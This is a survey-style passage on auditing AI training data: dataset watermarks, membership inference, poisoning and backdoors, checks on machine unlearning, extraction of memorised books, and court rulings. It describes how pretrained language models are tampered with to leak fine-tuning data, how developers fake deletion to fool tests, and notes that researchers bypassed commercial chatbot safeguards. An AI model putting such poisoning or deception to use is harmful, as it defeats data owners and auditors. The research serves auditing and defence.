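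*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by never publishing the string it tests for. It applies the idea behind data taggants, image marks that teach a model secret labels for random patterns, to language models. The owner chooses a secret prompt and response, then uses a model's gradients to design other text that will teach a model trained on it to answer the prompt with that response. Neither appears in the published text, so a developer can't search for them. In models trained from scratch, altered text making up less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough for a p-value below $10^{-55}$, with no loss on standard benchmarks.

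A p-value this small is possible because a language model's vocabulary is so large. Suppose the owner draws each token of the response at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. The top prediction of a model that wasn't trained on the altered text then matches any given token with a probability of 1 in 50,000, and the probability of 12 matches out of 12 is about $4\times10^{-57}$. The altered text may not work on a developer's model that differs from the owner's, however. Image poisons designed in a similar way lost much of their effect on other types of network.

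### Text from a watermarked model

Some developers watermark the text their language models generate so that software can later recognise it. In one common scheme, before generating each token, the program uses a secret key and the last few tokens to choose a random part of the vocabulary, called the green list, and makes the tokens in it more likely. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the green lists and count how many of a text's tokens are green. If each list contains a quarter of the vocabulary, about 25% of the tokens in ordinary text should be green, and watermarked text should have noticeably more.

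Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up a slight preference for the watermark's green tokens. They had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, mixed watermarked and ordinary pairs in various proportions, and fine-tuned an older model, Llama-1-7B, on each mixture. To detect the preference, an auditor counts the green tokens among the fine-tuned model's predictions. Out of 225,000 predictions, about 56,250 would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of 205. If 57,150 are green, or 25.4% instead of 25%, the p-value is about 0.000006.

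When the auditor could see the model's probabilities, watermarking 5% of the fine-tuning data was enough for a p-value below 0.00001. The auditor needed other text with the same watermark, but did not need to know which texts the developer had used. When the auditor could read only the model's replies, about 10% of the data had to be watermarked. If the auditor had the training texts, 1% was enough even with replies alone. That test scored 600,000 tokens, which takes roughly 10,000 queries.

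The test can falsely flag a model if the auditor's prompts contain watermarked text, because a model that repeats phrases from the prompt also repeats their green tokens. Without a correction for this, Sander and colleagues obtained an average p-value below $10^{-30}$ for a model that had never trained on watermarked data. When they scored each combination of tokens only once and left out those that build on phrases in the prompt, the average p-value for models not trained on watermarked data rose to 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

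A second round of fine-tuning on human-written text weakened the signal but did not erase it. In one test, the p-value rose from about $10^{-15}$ to about $10^{-8}$. The watermark's design mattered more. When the green list depended on only the previous token, 30,000 predictions gave a p-value of about $10^{-44}$. When it depended on the previous four, the p-value was about 0.04, because the model rarely encountered the same four tokens again. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the signal of a newer watermark, designed for commercial services, also passes to models trained on the output.

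A hospital could use this method for leaflets or summaries that a language model writes, provided the hospital has its own key. If it relied on a commercial service's watermark, other customers' text would carry the same mark, so a positive result would show only that the vendor had trained on that service's output.

The stated FPR may also be wrong for a particular key. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) tested 1,000 keys for each of several text watermarks. For the green-list scheme on computer code, 24% of the keys had an actual FPR above 1.5% when the nominal rate was 1%, probably because code often repeats the same sequences of tokens. An auditor can guard against this by also counting green tokens under thousands of unused keys and ranking the real key's count among theirs. The rank test then applies, as long as the auditor chooses the prompts without using the key.

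### STAMP: published and private rephrasings

Rastogi and colleagues use watermarking for a different purpose, to create several comparable versions of a text. Their method, STAMP, works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites each document several times, using a different watermark key for each version.
2. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private.
3. The auditor measures the suspect model's perplexity on every version and subtracts the average for the private versions from the figure for the published one.
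4. A paired t-test checks whether these differences are negative on average, which would mean that the model finds the published versions more predictable.

All the versions come from the same process, which removes a flaw in earlier tests that compared original documents with rewritten ones. Language models tend to assign higher probability to machine-written text whether or not they trained on it. A simple classifier distinguished original from rewritten text with an AUC above 0.8 on four of five collections, but could not distinguish two rewritten versions from each other.

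Rastogi and colleagues inserted four rewritten benchmarks into 6.7 billion tokens of other text and continued training Pythia 1B on the mixture. Each benchmark appeared once and made up less than 0.001% of the data. STAMP detected all four, with p-values ranging from 0.0007 for MMLU to 0.000007 for GSM8K. Rephrasings without watermarks also gave significant results, but with p-values roughly 20 to 200 times as large. The watermarks probably help by making the text slightly less predictable, and so more memorable. STAMP also detected 500 paper abstracts, with a p-value of about $3\times10^{-12}$, and 44 newsletter articles, with a p-value of 0.002.

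The rewriting can alter a text enough that its author wants corrections. Rastogi and colleagues showed researchers 40 rewritten abstracts of their own papers. The researchers preferred four to the originals, accepted 24 as they were, and wanted minor changes to 11 and major changes to one. A hospital that rewrote 10,000 notes couldn't ask its doctors to check them all, as a scientist could with an abstract before publishing it.

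Rastogi and colleagues found no false positives in their checks. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, tested many more keys and found that STAMP can exceed its stated FPR. They applied STAMP with 1,000 random sets of keys to models that had not trained on any of the rewritten texts. On MMLU, the actual FPR was 15.8% at a nominal 5%. STAMP's original procedure also trims the most extreme 5% of the differences. This pushed the average below zero, the direction that counts as evidence of training, and the FPR was too high for every model and dataset they tried.

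The t-test treats 1,000 questions as 1,000 independent observations. But an owner who uses the same key for every published version has made only one random choice. A model that happens to assign higher probability to that key's green tokens will also assign higher probability to the published version of many questions. With five private versions, a model that was never trained on the published ones still has about a one-in-six chance of favouring the published key over all the others, and adding more questions does not reduce that chance. The original checks were too few to rule out this kind of false positive.

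An owner could avoid the problem by choosing at random, separately for each document, which version to publish. Huang, Gong and Reiter choose between two marked versions of an image in this way. The auditor could then calculate the p-value from those random choices. STAMP's design already allows different keys for different documents, so this would require little extra work.

### Word pairs

Huang and colleagues designed their mark to have an exact false positive rate and to require only the model's replies. It makes certain pairs of words appear together more often than usual, because models tend to learn such accidental patterns from their training data.

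The owner lists words that are common in the dataset, leaving out the most frequent, and randomly draws 250 pairs of them as the secret key. If a document contains only one word of a pair, a language model judges whether adding the other word or removing the one already there would preserve the meaning. Another model then makes the edits. After three rounds, documents tend to contain both words of a pair or neither. For example, one science question changed from "Which best describes what keeps the Moon" to "Which is found by scientists to best describe what keeps the Moon". The first round made about three edits per question on average, and the later rounds made fewer.

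To test a suspect model, the auditor asks it 20,000 times to write a question. For every pair of words on the list, secret or not, the auditor measures the correlation between the two words in the model's output and subtracts their correlation in the original dataset. A pair counts as raised if the difference is at least 0.03. If the vendor did not train on the marked data, secret pairs should be raised no more often than other pairs.

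Let $N$ be the number of possible pairs, $K$ the number of raised pairs and $d$ the number of secret pairs. If $X$ of the secret pairs are raised, the p-value is

$$p = \sum_{i=X}^{\min(K,d)} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{d-i}}{\binom{N}{d}}.$$

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes the number of red balls among $d$ drawn from a bag of $N$ when $K$ of them are red. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 possible pairs are raised. Of 250 secret pairs, about 25 should be raised by chance. If 43 are, the p-value is about 0.0003.

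The proof uses the same reasoning as the rank test. If a model did not train on the marked data, its output determines which pairs are raised, and the secret pairs were drawn at random without influencing that output. The result therefore holds for any kind of model, even if the 20,000 replies resemble one another. Huang and colleagues tested 1,000 random keys on each of two such models, and the measured FPR generally stayed at or below the stated rate.

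They fine-tuned four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 marked questions from each of three benchmarks, using five different keys. At a threshold of 0.05, the test detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs. TRACE, another method that needs only replies, detected it in 36, and the reply-only version of the green-list test detected it in 10. STAMP, which also needs probabilities, had a median p-value below 0.05 in seven of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, even without the trimming. The comparison somewhat favours the word-pair method, because it used GPT-5 for its edits, while the other methods needed control over each token and used a much smaller model that allowed this.

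Detection became harder when Huang and colleagues mixed the marked questions with abstracts of research papers. The table gives the median p-value over five keys for one benchmark, ARC-Challenge.

| Model | Marked data only | 3.3% marked | 1.6% marked | 0.7% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.014 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.00004 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.19 |
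| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00000003 | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.048 |

The larger models kept the signal better, which is encouraging for audits of commercial systems. But with a median of 0.048, as many as two of the five runs may not have reached significance. All these experiments fine-tuned models for three epochs. Nobody has yet tested the method on pretraining, where one owner's text would usually make up far less than 0.7% of the training data.

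The mark remained detectable after moderate changes to the text. Huang and colleagues deleted words at random, replaced them with synonyms or inserted emojis, at rates of 20% or 30%, and the average p-value for LLaMA-3-8B stayed at or below 0.03. They do not claim that the mark would remain detectable if a developer rewrote the whole dataset to remove it.

It also changes the text less than full rewriting does. As judged by a language model, 96% of the marked MMLU questions kept their correct answer, compared with 82% to 84% of questions rewritten by two watermarking methods. A 4% error rate may be tolerable for a benchmark, but in medical notes it could mean 400 altered facts among 10,000 notes. A hospital would do better to add codes without changing the doctors' words.

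### Text that is already released

The hospital can't add any of these marks to notes the vendor already has, but older text sometimes contains a usable canary by accident. If the hospital's software assigned each note a long random document number and the hospital logged it, an auditor could rank the assigned numbers against unused ones, much as Wei and colleagues did with hashes. Sequential numbers would not work because they were not drawn at random. Each random number would probably appear only once or twice, so the auditor would have to pool thousands of them.

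Without any random mark, Zhang and colleagues accept one other kind of evidence, which is that the model reproduces a long passage word for word. If the auditor tries a set of prompts $\mathcal{P}$, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of outputs that could plausibly follow them, the FPR is roughly at most

$$\frac{|\mathcal{P}|}{|\mathcal{U}|},$$

provided all the outputs are about equally likely beforehand. Even if a 50-token passage had only two plausible choices at each token, there would be about $10^{15}$ possible versions. An auditor who tried 1,000 prompts would then have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of obtaining the right one from an innocent model. The calculation fails if the passage is formulaic, if the prompt gives it away or if other websites quote it. For most private notes the obstacle is power, since models can seldom reproduce a text that they have met only once or twice.

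## Poisoned data that strengthens membership tests, and tests of deletion

A typical record leaves such a faint trace in a model that a membership test can't detect it without many false positives. An attacker who can add examples to the training data can strengthen that trace, and a data owner could use the same technique to prepare records for an audit. Owners can also combine poisoning with membership inference to check whether a developer has honored a request to remove their data from a model.

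### Mislabelled copies of one record

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a vendor trained on a particular X-ray, and can add a few files to the training set. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) added copies of the example they were testing for, with a wrong label, which increases the difference that the original makes to the model's confidence. Exact copies would not help, because the model would memorise the X-ray from them and its confidence would be high whether or not the original was there.

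They first show that poisoning can work perfectly against a simple classifier that gives each record the majority label among, say, the five most similar training examples. The attacker adds four exact copies of the target record, two with the right label and two with a wrong one, and a slightly altered copy with the same wrong label. If the original is in the training set, the five closest examples are the original and its four exact copies, and the right label wins by three votes to two. Otherwise, the altered copy is the fifth closest example, and the wrong label wins.

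A neural network trained on mislabelled copies of an example learns the wrong label for it, which makes the correctly labelled original an outlier with a large effect on the model. The table shows the range of confidence in the correct label for one CIFAR-10 picture of a ship.

| Mislabelled copies | Original not in the training set | Original in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.98% to 100% | 99.99% to 100% |
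| 16 | 0% to 2.4% | 0.4% to 28.5% |

Without the copies, the two ranges almost coincide. With them, any confidence above 2.4% points to the original.

Tramèr and colleagues ran the LiRA membership test on 250 CIFAR-10 images. With eight mislabelled copies of each image in a training set of about 25,000, the true positive rate rose from 7% to 59% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. On CIFAR-100, poisoning raised it from 22% to 69%. The CIFAR-10 result would mean that the gap between the average scores with and without a record grew from about 1.6 to 3.3 standard deviations, if both sets of scores were normally distributed with equal spread and every record were equally exposed.

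Poisoning increased exposure most for the records that had been safest. Among the 5% of images that were hardest to detect, adding four mislabelled copies of each raised the TPR from 0.1% to 43%. For the easiest 5%, the TPR was already 73%, and poisoning hardly changed it. Poisoning also put the confidence scores of different images on a similar scale. With 16 copies per image, an attack that used a single threshold for all images and no reference models identified 43% of members at an FPR of 0.1%.

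The copies must all have the same wrong label. When Tramèr and colleagues gave each copy a different one, the test did worse at low false-positive rates than without poisoning. In their experiments, poisoning also reduced the model's accuracy on new images from 92% to 88%, because they poisoned 250 images at once and added as many as 4,000 mislabelled examples.

### Exposing a whole class, or a later training set

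An attacker can strengthen a membership test without having the disputed record. In *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) raised the exposure of a whole class using other pictures of the same kind. They added 1,000 mislabelled pictures of aeroplanes to a training set of 10,000 images. General features of aeroplanes no longer separated the correctly labelled pictures from the mislabelled ones, so the model had to memorise details of individual pictures. The membership-inference AUC for the aeroplane class rose from 0.69 to 0.93.

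Chen and colleagues also designed a clean-label version, which uses feature collision to alter correctly labelled pictures of other things so that their extracted features resemble those of aeroplanes. The attacker must know which network the developer uses to extract features, which is plausible when developers build on public models.

Two papers from 2024 study an earlier attack, in which the attacker tampers with a pretrained model and publishes it for others to fine-tune. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) start from a list of records that a developer might later use for fine-tuning. They train language models to memorise those records before release. Fine-tuning then reinforces the model's memory of the records in the developer's dataset, while its memory of the others fades. They instead make image models perform unusually badly on the listed records, so that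 any later improvement stands out. The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary pretrained model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| Text with invented personal details | 24.2% | 96.3% |
| MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records | 2.4% | 93.3% |

The tampering barely affected performance after fine-tuning on the first two datasets. On the hospital records, the tampered model had a lower loss than the ordinary one, so a developer would have had little reason to suspect it. The attack could also lead an auditor to wrongly accuse a vendor of using the hospital's notes, when the vendor had only fine-tuned a language model that somebody else had already trained on them.

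Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered a pretrained model's parameters so that fine-tuning would store individual training examples in them. They recovered dozens of examples from image and text models, and could infer membership with 100% accuracy from queries alone. Even with DP-SGD, the standard method of differentially private training, the leakage came close to the maximum that the privacy guarantee allows. A weak guarantee (a large epsilon) is therefore unsafe when the pretrained model is untrusted, although developers sometimes accept one because attacks usually extract much less than the bound permits.

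### Marks designed to be memorised

Data owners can use the same idea on their own records. *Anonymity Unveiled* presents MembershipTracker, which makes small changes to a user's images so that a model trained on them will memorise them strongly, then uses membership inference to detect that memorisation. Marking between 0.005% and 0.1% of the training set was enough for an average true positive rate of 100%, with no false positives observed.

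An auditor would need to interpret the mislabelled copies in *Truth Serum* differently. Tramèr and colleagues assume that the model trained on the copies and test only whether it also trained on the original. A hospital that released both together would usually want to know whether the vendor had used any of them. This would be obvious for the ship, because training on the copies alone reduced the model's confidence from nearly 100% to below 3%. Testing for the original separately would matter if the vendor had a licence for the files containing the copies but not for those containing the original.

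A vendor's model trained on mislabelled copies of a patient's X-ray would probably misdiagnose that X-ray. Others could also detect more easily that the X-ray was in the training data, since anyone with the image and access to the model's confidence scores could run the test, perhaps without reference models. The hospital could avoid both problems by marking synthetic records that belong to no real patient. A positive result would then show that the vendor had used the collection, which is often all the hospital needs to prove.

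Backdoor marks do not strengthen membership tests as mislabelled copies do. In *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?*, Goto, Ashizawa and colleagues (2023) ran LiRA on CIFAR-10 models with different kinds of poisoning. The AUC was 0.60 without poisoning and 0.92 to 0.98 with mislabelled copies, but only 0.55 to 0.57 with a BadNets backdoor. With a less conspicuous backdoor called TaCT, it was 0.50 to 0.52, about the same as guessing. They found that mislabelled copies made the target records outliers in the model's internal activity, while backdoors left them among the ordinary records. A hospital that plants a backdoor should therefore test for the trigger and not expect membership tests on its unmarked records to improve.

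Backdoors can interfere with other attacks too. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) reports that researchers have found that a backdoor can make it harder to copy a model through queries. This could hinder an auditor who wants to copy a vendor's model to examine the copy's parameters.

### Testing deletion with a private trigger

Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have companies erase their data. Deleting a file from storage does not change a model that has already trained on it. To remove the file's influence, the developer has to retrain the model without the file or use machine unlearning, which adjusts the existing model.

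Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, propose a way for users to check this:

1. Before uploading data, a user secretly chooses a random trigger, such as four pixels, and a random target label. The user adds the trigger to some of the images and gives them that label.
2. Once the model is trained, the user queries it with triggered images to confirm that the backdoor works.
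3. The user asks the developer to delete the data.
4. The user queries the model again with $n$ triggered images and counts how many get the target label.

The null hypothesis is that the developer deleted the data, so a false positive is again a false accusation. Let $q$ be the probability of the target label if the developer deleted the data, and $p$ the probability if it did not. If the user makes an accusation at $t$ or more hits, the rates of false accusations and missed violations are

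$$\alpha = \sum_{k=t}^{n}\binom{n}{k}q^k(1-q)^{n-k}, \qquad \beta = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

On CIFAR-10, $q$ was 7.75% and $p$ was 95.67%. With 30 queries, a user who wants $\alpha$ to be at most 0.1% needs at least nine hits to accuse the developer. An honest developer's model would produce two or three hits on average, and a dishonest developer's about 29.

In the main experiments, 5% of users marked half of their data. The table gives the average success rates of the triggers and the resulting $\beta$ for 30 queries. The last column shows results when the developer tries to remove backdoors with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers from a trained model.

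| Data | Success if kept ($p$) | Success if deleted ($q$) | Missed violations ($\beta$) | $\beta$ with Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.6% | 11.0% | $3\times10^{-22}$ | $5\times10^{-5}$ |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.7% | 7.8% | $4\times10^{-24}$ | $1\times10^{-7}$ |
| ImageNet | 93.9% | 0.1% | $2\times10^{-34}$ | $2\times10^{-23}$ |
| News articles | 95.6% | 26.5% | $7\times10^{-12}$ | not applicable |

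These error rates describe an average user whose $p$ and $q$ are known exactly. Individual triggers varied, and some worked on models that had never trained on them, probably because another user had chosen a similar trigger and the same label. A user with such a trigger would wrongly accuse an honest developer. On CIFAR-10, 3.8% of single users could not keep $\beta$ below 0.1%, but the share fell to less than 0.001% when three users pooled their results. Sommer and colleagues also suggest that each user plant several triggers and rely on the one with the lowest success rate. A user could avoid estimating $q$ by applying the rank test for canaries, comparing the planted trigger with unused ones from the same list.

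The method needs at least a few dozen examples per user. It also requires that the developer can't tell which user is sending the queries, because a developer who could tell could give that user answers from a separate model. To simulate deletion, the experiments used users whose data, or triggers, the model had never trained on. They therefore show that the test can recognise complete retraining, but not how it performs when a developer deletes data with a faster, approximate method.

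### When the signal disappears but the influence may remain

A trigger can stop working even though the model still retains something of the user's other records. *TAPE* (2025) reports that when approximate unlearning had reduced accuracy on the marked examples to 0%, accuracy on the genuine deleted examples was still around 80%. This does not prove that the model remembered the genuine examples, because accuracy on new data was also about 80%. Still, the trigger's disappearance is weak evidence that the model has forgotten the unmarked records.

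*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of deletion tests, describes a reverse scheme, in which a hidden backdoor becomes active only once the developer removes a particular subset of the data. A developer can't pass this test merely by suppressing a response.

Many researchers use membership inference instead, and count a deleted record as forgotten if the test no longer identifies it as a member. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *SMI* that this is a mistake, because a membership classifier learns to separate members from records the model never trained on, and a deleted record may resemble neither after unlearning. For example, some methods train the model to perform worse on the deleted record. An unusually high loss would then look like non-membership, although it is a trace of the deletion.

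Their own method estimates how far the deleted records have moved towards non-members. It treats the features of the deleted records, $F_u$, as a mixture of those of members, $F_m$, and non-members, $F_n$:

$$F_u \approx (1-\rho)F_m + \rho F_n.$$

If a feature averages 10 for members, 4 for non-members and 5.5 for deleted records, $\rho$ is 0.75. The actual method uses many features and matches how they vary together, and it needs no reference models. But if deleted records form a distinct third group, no mixture of members and non-members can describe them exactly, so $\rho$ is at best an approximation.

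Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, tested whether an outsider can distinguish deleted records from records that were never used. After perfect deletion, a test with an FPR of 1% would have a TPR of 1%. At that FPR, their test reached a TPR of at least 20% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and up to 54% on seven-word sequences from Wikipedia, against a method that reverses training on the deleted records. They targeted vulnerable records and modelled each one separately, whereas earlier evaluations mostly averaged over random records. They found that most approximate methods did not closely match retraining.

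Deleting some records from a model can change how exposed the others are to membership inference. Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks*, found that one unlearning method often weakened the membership signal of both deleted and retained data, while another strengthened it for the retained data. Deleting one patient's records could therefore make it easier to tell that another patient's records were used in training.

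Membership tests can also wrongly suggest that an honest developer kept deleted data. Because of the near-copy problem that Liu and colleagues found, a patient's letter could still test positive after deletion if another clinic's files contain a similar letter. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) proposes testing the deleted subset as a whole, which suits the many deletion requests that cover more than one record.

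### Checking the model's internal changes

A dishonest developer can fake deletion by changing a model's answers while leaving its knowledge intact. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) demonstrated this in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, for requests to delete either a whole class or individual records. Their deceptions changed the final layer or the returned probabilities, and fooled output-based tests about 97% of the time.

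They propose comparing the internal representations of the original and updated models. The auditor measures four kinds of change for each deleted record, including how far its representation has moved and whether its nearest neighbours are still the same. Any update shifts all representations, so the auditor subtracts the change in comparable retained records. The auditor then randomly reassigns records between the two groups to see how large a difference chance could produce, and at least two of the four measures must show a larger one. This test was right 98.9% of the time for classes and 94.9% for individual records, and rejected more than 99% of the deceptions.

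The auditor needs both models and a trustworthy way to read their internal activity, but doesn't need their parameters. The test also assumes that the developer submits the model it uses. A positive result shows that the developer changed how the model represents the deleted records, but not that the model now matches one trained without them.

It may be impossible to tell from a model alone whether its developer carried out a deletion request. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that different datasets can produce the same model, so a developer could sometimes satisfy a request without changing the model. It concludes that an auditor can check only whether the developer followed a suitable procedure. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022) designed a cryptographic protocol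 for this check, in which the developer proves that it ran the unlearning procedure correctly and that the record is absent from the new training set. They implemented it for simple regression models and neural networks. The proof covers only the training set and model that the developer puts forward, so it can't rule out that the developer kept the old model or another copy of the data.

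## How data use is established in courts and by disclosure rules

Courts in the United States, Britain and Germany have ruled on several disputes over AI training data since 2025. As evidence, the owners of the works relied on the developers' files, admissions, or model outputs that reproduced the works. None of the rulings described here rests on a membership test, a canary or a planted backdoor. The developers mostly did not deny using the data, so the courts had to decide whether the use was lawful.

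### Reproduced text as evidence

A model that reproduces a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt was almost certainly trained on that passage, since even a model that predicts text very well rarely gets every token right. A model that gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9 will produce the whole passage only about once in 200 attempts ($0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$).

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used this to measure how much of a particular book a particular model has memorised. They took 100 tokens from the book, gave the model the first 50, and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

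$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100}\Pr(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

They repeated this every ten characters throughout the book. A passage counted as extractable if $p$ was at least 0.1%. Computing $p$ requires the model's token probabilities, which anyone can obtain when the developer has published the parameters.

The tests covered 200 books and 14 models. The table shows how much of two books lies within passages that a model would reproduce with at least the given probability. The three models in the table were all trained on Books3, a collection of pirated books that includes both titles.

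| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
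| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

About 96% of the Harry Potter book was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B at the 0.1% threshold. The researchers also got the model to generate a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, starting from the book's first few words.

To check for false positives, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on four books published after the models' training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold. In the example they describe in detail, the most likely passage had a probability of about 1 in 10 quadrillion. Zhang and colleagues criticise estimating a false positive rate by varying the text while keeping the model fixed, as these controls do. The objection is weaker here because the threshold is about 10 trillion times higher than that passage's probability.

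Reproducing a passage shows that the model trained on those words, but not that the developer had the owner's copy. One of the controls was Phi 4, a model whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. It could still reproduce parts of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, but those parts were quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had probably learned from other sources.

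### Why most training data can't be extracted

Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages, although it had trained on the collection. For most of the 200 books, less than 2% of the text was extractable. With 800 tokens of context instead of 50, the extractable share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%, but other books levelled off much lower.

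Extracting a long passage is convincing evidence of training because a model is very unlikely to produce one by chance, but the same low probability means that extraction can miss small effects of training. Banaei and colleagues found that training once on a document made each token about 2% more probable on average. Over 50 tokens, this multiplies the probability of the passage by $1.02^{50}$, or about 2.7. If the model had a one in $10^{15}$ chance of producing the passage before, it would still practically never produce it afterwards. A comparison with a good reference model might detect the change, but an auditor looking for reproduced text would find nothing.

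Extraction from commercial models has given similarly uneven results. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards of the Claude and GPT models. The settings differed between models, so the figures do not rank them. Most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the text.

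### The developer's own files

In Bartz v. Anthropic, a US case that authors brought against the maker of Claude, the decisive evidence came from discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. It showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on books was fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. The pirate libraries' file lists identified the books, so no author had to show that a model had learned from their book.

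Model outputs played little part. Ahmed and colleagues note that the plaintiffs in Bartz and in a parallel case against Meta, Kadrey v. Meta, did not demonstrate substantial extraction of their works. The results of Cooper and colleagues suggest that this would have been hard. No model they tested could reproduce more than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the first plaintiff named in the Meta case. The book was certainly in the training data, so if the court had treated extraction as the test of use, it would have wrongly found that the book was not used.

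Training files were also central to Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence. Ross trained its legal search engine on about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from court opinions. The contractors who wrote the memos based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database.

A question might resemble a headnote because both paraphrase the same opinion, so the trial court compared each question with both the headnote and the opinion. According to the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), the trial court started with 2,830 headnotes that Ross's own expert had identified as close matches. It found that for 2,243 of them, the question was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. Like the reference model in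 a membership test, the opinion showed how much similarity to expect without copying. But the court could compare the texts directly, so it did not need to infer copying from the search engine's behaviour.

On appeal, Ross did not contest the copying. The appeals court ruled on 29 September 2026 that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had not made fair use of them. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes this as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross's system returned passages from existing opinions and generated no text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect other parties to test how far the reasoning extends to generative AI.

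### Watermarks in pictures

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability accepted that it had trained the model on at least some of Getty's pictures. Some images from early versions of the model contained distorted copies of the watermark that Getty prints across its previews. The watermark was an accidental data mark, and a poor one by the standards of a planned audit. It could show that watermarked previews were in the training data, but not which photographs were used or whether they came from Getty's site or from copies elsewhere.

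Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. An audit could not have supplied that evidence, because a model behaves the same wherever it is trained. In November 2025 the High Court rejected the remaining copyright claim, holding that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures. Getty won only a limited trademark claim over the watermarks in the outputs.

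### Reproduced lyrics in Munich

A week later, the Munich Regional Court in Germany reached a different conclusion about whether a model can contain a work. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for musicians, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), sets out the evidence in detail.

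GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were. They had switched off web search in the custom versions of the chatbot they used, so that the model could not look the lyrics up. The answers contained recognisable lyrics, often with errors. OpenAI objected that the lawyers had provoked these outputs. To show how a user could do this, it gave the chatbot 13 small puzzles, including 6 times 6. Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs.

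The court found that this example helped GEMA, because GEMA's own prompts were nothing like it. The difference also matters statistically, because OpenAI's puzzles supplied the lyrics one word at a time, so a model that had never trained on the songs could have solved them. GEMA's questions supplied little more than a title. The court found the lyrics too long and complex for the model to have reproduced them by chance, though it did not calculate a probability. Under German civil procedure, judges decide whether the evidence convinces them and do not need a stated error rate.

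GEMA did not have to prove that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, since both sides agreed that it had. The court used the model's outputs to establish that the model had memorised the lyrics and therefore contained copies of them. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025), an English summary, suggests that comparing the outputs with the original lyrics would have convinced the court even without knowledge of the training data. The judgment is more cautious, endorsing this comparison when the training data are known and mentioning other methods for when they are not.

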